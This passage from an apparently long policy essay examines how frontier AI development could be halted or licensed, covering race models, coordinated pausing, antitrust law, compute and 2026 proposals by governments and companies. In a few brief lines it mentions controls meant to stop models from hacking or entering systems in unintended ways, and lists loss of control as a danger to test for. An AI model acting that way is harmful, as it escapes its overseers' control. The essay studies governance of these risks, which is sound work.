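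Developers planning a halt would also talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran experimental markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without chat between them. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, but most in the medium-sized ones. If AI developers behave the same way, letting six of them negotiate might help a halt as much as licensing only two.

### The race model

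Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race for powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus s. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

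Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It overtakes if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, so it is more cautious when its lead is bigger and less cautious when there is more enmity. If skills are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second by 1/(n + 1) on average, and the chance of disaster is as follows.

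| Teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

In this model, most of the danger comes from adding a second team. At full enmity, cutting ten teams to three lowers the risk by 16 points, and halving the enmity among those three lowers it by another 22. If a licensing scheme can't be limited to one developer, then, whether it has three or five matters less than how much each licensee would mind losing. Profit sharing is meant to make losing matter less to them. Bostrom's open global investment, for example, would spread stakes in one another's success.

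The zeros in the first row depend on the model's assumption that choosing s = 1 guarantees a safe system. A lone team chooses s = 1 because it has no competitors. If nobody knows how to build a safe system, as MIRI argues, a monopoly can still cause a disaster, however patient it is. The model also allows only one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, and the teams can't sign an agreement.

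Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. This complicates a halt, because developers can't check that rivals have stopped without learning a lot about them. But the result depends on teams having no way to make an agreement, and the information that speeds up a race may also let them end it.

### Whether a lead buys time to stop

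In the model, safety comes from the size of the lead, and MacAskill makes a similar argument for a monopoly. He writes in a note for Forethought that a project with no close competitor would have "breathing space" to slow down while AI improved very quickly, and that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

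The project's lead may be only a few months. If competitors' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and their methods become ten times as efficient each year, their effective compute grows 50-fold a year. A training run three times larger than theirs would then put the project about three and a half months ahead, and one ten times larger about seven months. A longer pause would require an enforced limit on outsiders. That limit would give the project less reason to train the huge models that MacAskill would fund to get ahead, and those models might be the ones that make a halt necessary.

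Supporters of open research reply that a monopoly would use its extra time badly, because too few people would see what it was doing. Outside evaluators mostly depend on what companies choose to show them, and they have to know what to ask for, so they tend to miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Under a scheme such as Plan A, which would publish frontier research, engineers at rival companies would have the expertise and a motive to find fault. They could read the details of a new training method and object before anyone used it at scale.

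Both claims are plausible, and they apply to different steps of a halt. Someone is more likely to notice a problem when there are many informed outsiders, and a developer with a long lead loses less by stopping once the problem is found. Publishing methods also shortens the lead, because competitors can copy them. A licensing scheme could keep both benefits by giving outside reviewers full access to a small number of licensees without publishing the methods. The reviewers would need the right to raise an alarm in public, because otherwise a licensee could suppress their findings.

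### When a short list is harder to stop

A licensee with few competitors earns more, so it may have more to lose from a halt. In the Cournot model of competition, each firm's earnings are proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of firms. Compared with one of ten licensees, a single licensee would earn about 30 times as much, and one of three would earn about eight times as much. A halt that took its models off the market would cost it correspondingly more, and it could spend some of its earnings on fighting the order.

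A few licensed developers might welcome a halt that stops only training, whether or not there was any danger. They would save most of their research spending and go on selling their existing models, with no newcomer to undercut them. A regulator should therefore expect them to resist a halt on sales but readily accept a halt on training, and should treat that readiness with suspicion.

When there are only a few licensees, each has more political weight because, like Boeing, it is hard to replace. A government may also own a licensee, and a treaty that requires unanimity would let that government veto the halt.

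A state-owned monopoly is the extreme case, because there may be nobody outside it with the power to order a halt. The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own nuclear reactors. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by international nuclear safety experts, the designers told other plants about the effect but had not corrected it by 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. No competitor, independent regulator or court could make the designers stop and fix it.

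The off switches in MacAskill's plan would give foreign founders the power to halt the project. A purely national project would have no similar check unless the country's legislature created a body that could overrule the government's own project and placed that body's staff inside the data centre.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a halt among several developers comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

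1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and anything similar, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
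5. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher threshold for restarting than for stopping, perhaps by requiring the model to pass more varied and demanding tests. They leave open where either threshold should be and how similar two models have to be for the pause to cover both. Developers would argue over these points first, since the answers determine who has to stop.

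The plan comes in four versions. Felstead considers how each would fare under American competition law, which Americans call antitrust law.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides on restarting | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| A contract among developers | The developers | The developers together | High |
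| One auditor with a contract with each developer | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a joint contract, but real |
| A legal duty to pause | A regulator | The regulator | Very little |

Alaga and Schuett think the single auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal duty. They concede that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a friendly critique, adds that developers who fear falling behind will need a much clearer explanation of why the drawbacks are worth accepting.

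Developers could also abuse the scheme. A leader might report a false alarm to hold back its competitors, or a developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up. The scheme also discourages developers from reporting dangers in their own models, because a developer that does so has to stop and will probably restart last. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting everyone restart at the same time, but the others would then have to wait for the slowest repair.

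In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let China catch up, because American developers wouldn't stop for long enough, export controls limited Chinese companies' access to chips, and those companies had less reason to build frontier models. The last reason is much weaker now. If American models are about seven months ahead, as Finke estimates, a six-month pause by American developers alone would use up nearly all of their lead.

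OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September were voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and no agreement required Anthropic or Google DeepMind to stop as well.

### The obstacle in competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause could look much the same to a court, since rival companies would be promising one another not to build or launch new models. Whatever would make the pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove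 that the agreement existed. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A court might treat the risk of a global catastrophe differently, but Felstead thinks a company's lawyers would first consider the possibility of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, which a friendly federal government couldn't prevent.

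An agreement between competing developers to halt could violate antitrust law. Having only one licensee avoids this problem because no such agreement is needed, but cutting the number of licensees from ten to three doesn't. A halt ordered under a statute or a licence condition also avoids it, because developers would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with competitors. The power to order a halt may therefore matter more in a licensing scheme than the number of licensees.

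The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

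Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The race model gives some support to both views, because a leader has more room to be cautious than its rivals, and a slowdown that freezes everyone's position suits the leader best.

A lawsuit that month accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The companies meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs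 the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao, from the other side of politics, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Some senators had been more sympathetic and tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). But when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition experts in November whether AI companies needed an exemption, nearly all of them opposed one (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned that companies in other industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. The most common view was that official guidance would be enough, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would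 challenge a particular plan.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants the new version to say when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

### What six companies promised at the White House

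On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had that day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI of every kind. Mascellino lists the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
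- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually contain the same measures, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

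None of these terms requires a company to stop. A company that finds a dangerous capability has to fix the problem, but it can keep training while it does so. It doesn't have to tell the other five companies, and they don't have to pause if they hear of it. The accord includes the testing and repair in Alaga and Schuett's plan, but not the pauses or the restart test. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could order companies to stop, but only if Congress gave it the power.

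The regular meetings would be an obvious place for the six companies to agree on a halt, but doing so would be risky under antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled in the Socony-Vacuum case that oil companies had broken the Sherman Act by working together to raise prices, even though they said federal officials had known and approved. If the six companies agreed to stop training, the president's signature on the accord would probably not protect them.

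## Moving from today's companies to licensed developers

A regulator can halt every permitted developer only after a law has established which developers are permitted. Nobody currently needs permission to train AI models, and the companies that might lose the right to do so already have the chips, staff and model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address how to move from this situation to their proposed consortium, but later proposals describe parts of the transition.

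### Licensees, chips and staff

The first licensees would probably be today's leaders, since few other organisations know how to run a frontier project. An open competition would be fairer, but it might take a year, and the leaders would either keep training in the meantime or sit idle. A legislature could give the leaders provisional licences with a fixed end date and make them apply again alongside everyone else. These licences should expire without a vote. The "temporary" permission to keep smallpox virus has lasted since 1999 because the World Health Assembly kept voting to extend it.

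A long notice period would cause companies to rush through large training runs before the law took effect. If OpenAI stopped serving customers, it could complete a run at MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days with the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. Ninety days' notice would leave time for almost four such runs. A bill could instead cover every run that begins after its publication. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal penalties, but Congress could still refuse a licence to a company that had rushed.

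A company without a licence could keep selling its existing models, train smaller ones, or adapt a licensee's models. It could also work for a licensee as a subcontractor.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so a consortium could take over the contracts. At $2 an hour per chip, renting a million H100s would cost about $17.5 billion a year. Suitable data centres would be harder to obtain than the chips, because few commercial ones could keep out a determined state, and the largest new ones take around two years to build.

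Staffing may be the hardest part of the transition. Under the strictest security that Haydn Belfield describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, employees might work in cramped rooms without windows, leave their phones outside, give up Slack and Zoom, answer questions about their finances and drug use, and need approval to attend a conference abroad. Some government sites admit only citizens. A private American employer can't exclude foreigners unless the government requires it, so companies can't adopt all of these rules until a licence requires them. Belfield expects the rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. MacAskill thinks an international project would have less difficulty with staffing than a national one, because some researchers would accept the restrictions for a project that no single country controlled.

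### Compensation and American law

Belfield estimates that buying the leading companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing them. Anthropic alone was worth more than $900 billion in June 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would seize the companies anyway and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump was open in June to a middle course, partial government ownership. Free-market groups oppose that too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

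The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, but courts rarely award anything when a regulation only lowers the property's value. The government might therefore owe nothing for a law that stopped a company from training larger models, even if the law halved the company's value, so the owners would have a strong reason to fight it.

The most disputed power is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president might use it to make companies accept government contracts and to control who gets essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, so the project would have exclusivity without nationalising any company. The paper warns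 that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. On that reading, officials could get new chips first but couldn't tell OpenAI to stop using the chips it already has.

A lasting exclusive licence would almost certainly need a statute. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties already use the act as a general tool of economic policy, but a court might still stop a president who used it to close an industry to competitors. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. Export controls took effect within hours in June 2026, but they restricted access to finished models.

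### Three routes

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would stop work on the most capable AI at home and later turn their moratoriums into a treaty. The first country to stop would lose ground to rivals that carry on. A government could avoid this by passing a moratorium that takes effect only once named rivals have passed theirs. Treaties often have a similar rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took effect only after 65 states had ratified it. But the 1996 treaty against nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify, and it has never taken effect because some of them, including the United States and China, haven't done so.

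MacAskill proposes a project that would hire today's AI companies as contractors. A few democracies would first form a group so that they could bargain together, and then make a deal with the United States. The project would own the models, so nobody would have to buy a company, and researchers would stay with their current employers. The project could dismiss a contractor that behaved badly, but after a few years it might have nobody else to hire, because the other companies would have had no chance to train comparable models.

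Belfield's route starts smaller and has five phases:

1. Allied governments agree on the money, site and private partners for a pilot. Other buyers have already ordered the current chips, so the governments commit themselves to buying the next generation.
2. The pilot trains one frontier model under strict safety and security rules. Members get access through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country receive the weights under guard.
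3. If the pilot succeeds, members decide whether to pay for a larger cluster. They face the same decision every year or two, as CERN's members did with each new accelerator.
4. The remaining companies and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it.
5. Adversaries stay outside, but the partnership shows them evidence of what it is training, much as the United States and Russia have checked each other's missiles.

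| | Moratoriums, then a treaty | A contract with companies | Belfield's phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A few countries stop top-tier work at home | Democracies form a group and bargain with Washington | Allies pay for a pilot |
| Start of exclusivity | Before the consortium exists | When the treaty takes effect | Phase 4 at the earliest, through chip sales |
| Today's companies | Stop top-tier work | Compete for the contract | Carry on, and join later |
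| What owners get | Nothing, unless the law provides it | Fees, and a chance to buy shares | Profits as partners |
| If the process stalls | A ban in a few countries | The race continues | The race has one more competitor |

The last row may matter most to a designer, since any of these routes could stall. A stalled moratorium would still leave fewer developers at work, but a stalled partnership could make the race worse, because its members would have built a new frontier cluster without removing any of the old ones.

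### Before inspection works

Harack, Trager and colleagues think states might need about five years before they can check each other's data centres reliably. The wait is shorter inside one country, because a regulator can send examiners to the known sites and order companies to open their records. Rival states would at first have to rely on satellite images, power use and chip sales.

Belfield's fourth phase depends on chip sales. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year and the partnership bought everything new, it would own half the stock after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. But the other companies would still have every chip they started with, so the partnership would pull ahead without keeping anyone below the 10²⁷ FLOP line. OpenAI, for example, could still finish a run of that size in 23 days. Belfield says this phase would not ban private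 training, so a scheme that needs exclusivity would have to add a law and send inspectors to the older sites.

Members of a pilot could also reassure rivals by sharing some of the information they exchange, such as when a training run will begin and how much computing power it will use.

### Why the United States might join or refuse

Allies could pay part of the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight other founders, who together would hold 15 percent of the shares, would contribute $150 billion of that. But Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run in 2028 will cost only $6.6 billion. The founders' share would then be about $1 billion, which would hardly persuade the US government to share control.

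Allies' role in the supply chain is a better argument. They could promise the project priority access to advanced chips, and persuade ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand production. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets, or build a rival project. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would take far greater risks if they believed superintelligence was close. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China.

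Some European politicians want more independence anyway. On 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen put forward a motion declaring that access to AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries (*Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, 2026). They asked their government to work with European partners on the computing, research and talent needed for frontier models. ASML gives the Netherlands more leverage than most countries of its size.

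Washington might reject the partnership because it would have to share decisions and benefits, and because an ally might leak secrets. Belfield would reassure it by keeping the clusters in the United States, putting American agencies in charge of security and probably leaving final decisions to the US government. Each concession makes the deal less attractive to the other partners.

The other reason to refuse is competition with China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, as saying that an approval agency would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". He was objecting to ordinary domestic regulation, and an exclusive licence that didn't include China would be much more exposed to the same objection.

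### What non-members would be offered or threatened with

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, countries that stay out but respect the training limit would get a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable, as well as profits and model access. Countries that neither join nor respect the limit would risk losing AI-related trade under MacAskill's plan and access to advanced chips under Belfield's.

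Company leaders have made a milder version of this offer. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that in June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane presented common standards as a path to continued access to frontier models.

A threat to withhold chips works only on countries that need to import them. China needs imported chips less as its own factories improve, so it may have good reasons to sign a treaty now but weaker reasons to stay in it later. A treaty that runs for decades would need to offer China benefits it could not replace by making its own chips.

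### Regulators under political pressure

All three routes rely on national regulators to restrain companies that their own governments want to succeed. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators independent enough from politics to shut down projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Critics object that no agency in a one-party state has that independence. Chinese regulators follow the Party's priorities and enforce AI rules in campaigns, strictly at some times and loosely at others.

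Local officials may also protect a company that brings growth and prestige. After China began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province could similarly help its leading AI company hide a training run.

Civil nuclear power suggests a partial remedy. China's nuclear regulators work inside Party-led ministries, but IAEA inspectors also visit Chinese sites under a treaty. A licensing treaty could likewise require technical competence and outside inspection without relying on the regulators' independence. That should help against local evasion, which Beijing has its own reasons to stop. It would help much less if Beijing decided to break the treaty.

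American regulators would face pressure from investors. Belfield puts technology companies at around a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index, and doubts that any US government would risk bringing the market down. Suspending a leading developer's licence might have that effect.

### Where governments and companies stand at the end of 2026

The main proposals from governments and company leaders in 2026 do not include an exclusive licence. On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, shared incident reports, and perhaps a new international body to verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories include Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, which are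 all on MacAskill's list of founders. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) went further, calling on every country to license AI both before development and before release, and to make companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe". Any company could apply, so this is not an exclusive licence either. But nobody can give that guarantee for the most capable systems today, so a regulator that took the word "guarantee" literally would in effect ban them.

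The American government opposes this. Linford (2026), in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. But the United States and China opened talks on AI safety at about the same time.

Three company leaders published plans in the summer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from 10 June, would require independent tests of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei also wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. That would keep some countries from developing the most capable AI, but any company inside the coalition could still train it. He adds that stronger measures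 may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon.

Altman's plan appeared in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants an American-led forum that sets AI standards and makes the technology available to countries and companies that follow them. OpenAI's domestic proposals are weaker than Anthropic's because, as Khan points out, the evaluator it proposes could not block a model.

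*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, proposes an oversight body modelled on FINRA, which American brokers fund and which regulates them under federal supervision. Developers would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

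All three plans would let newcomers into the top tier, but perhaps few would join. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the leading companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to pass certification, while start-ups would find it much harder.

Hassabis's idea has progressed furthest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a July report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of this kind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its reviews might eventually become compulsory for any company that wants to sell a model, but companies would not need a licence to train one.
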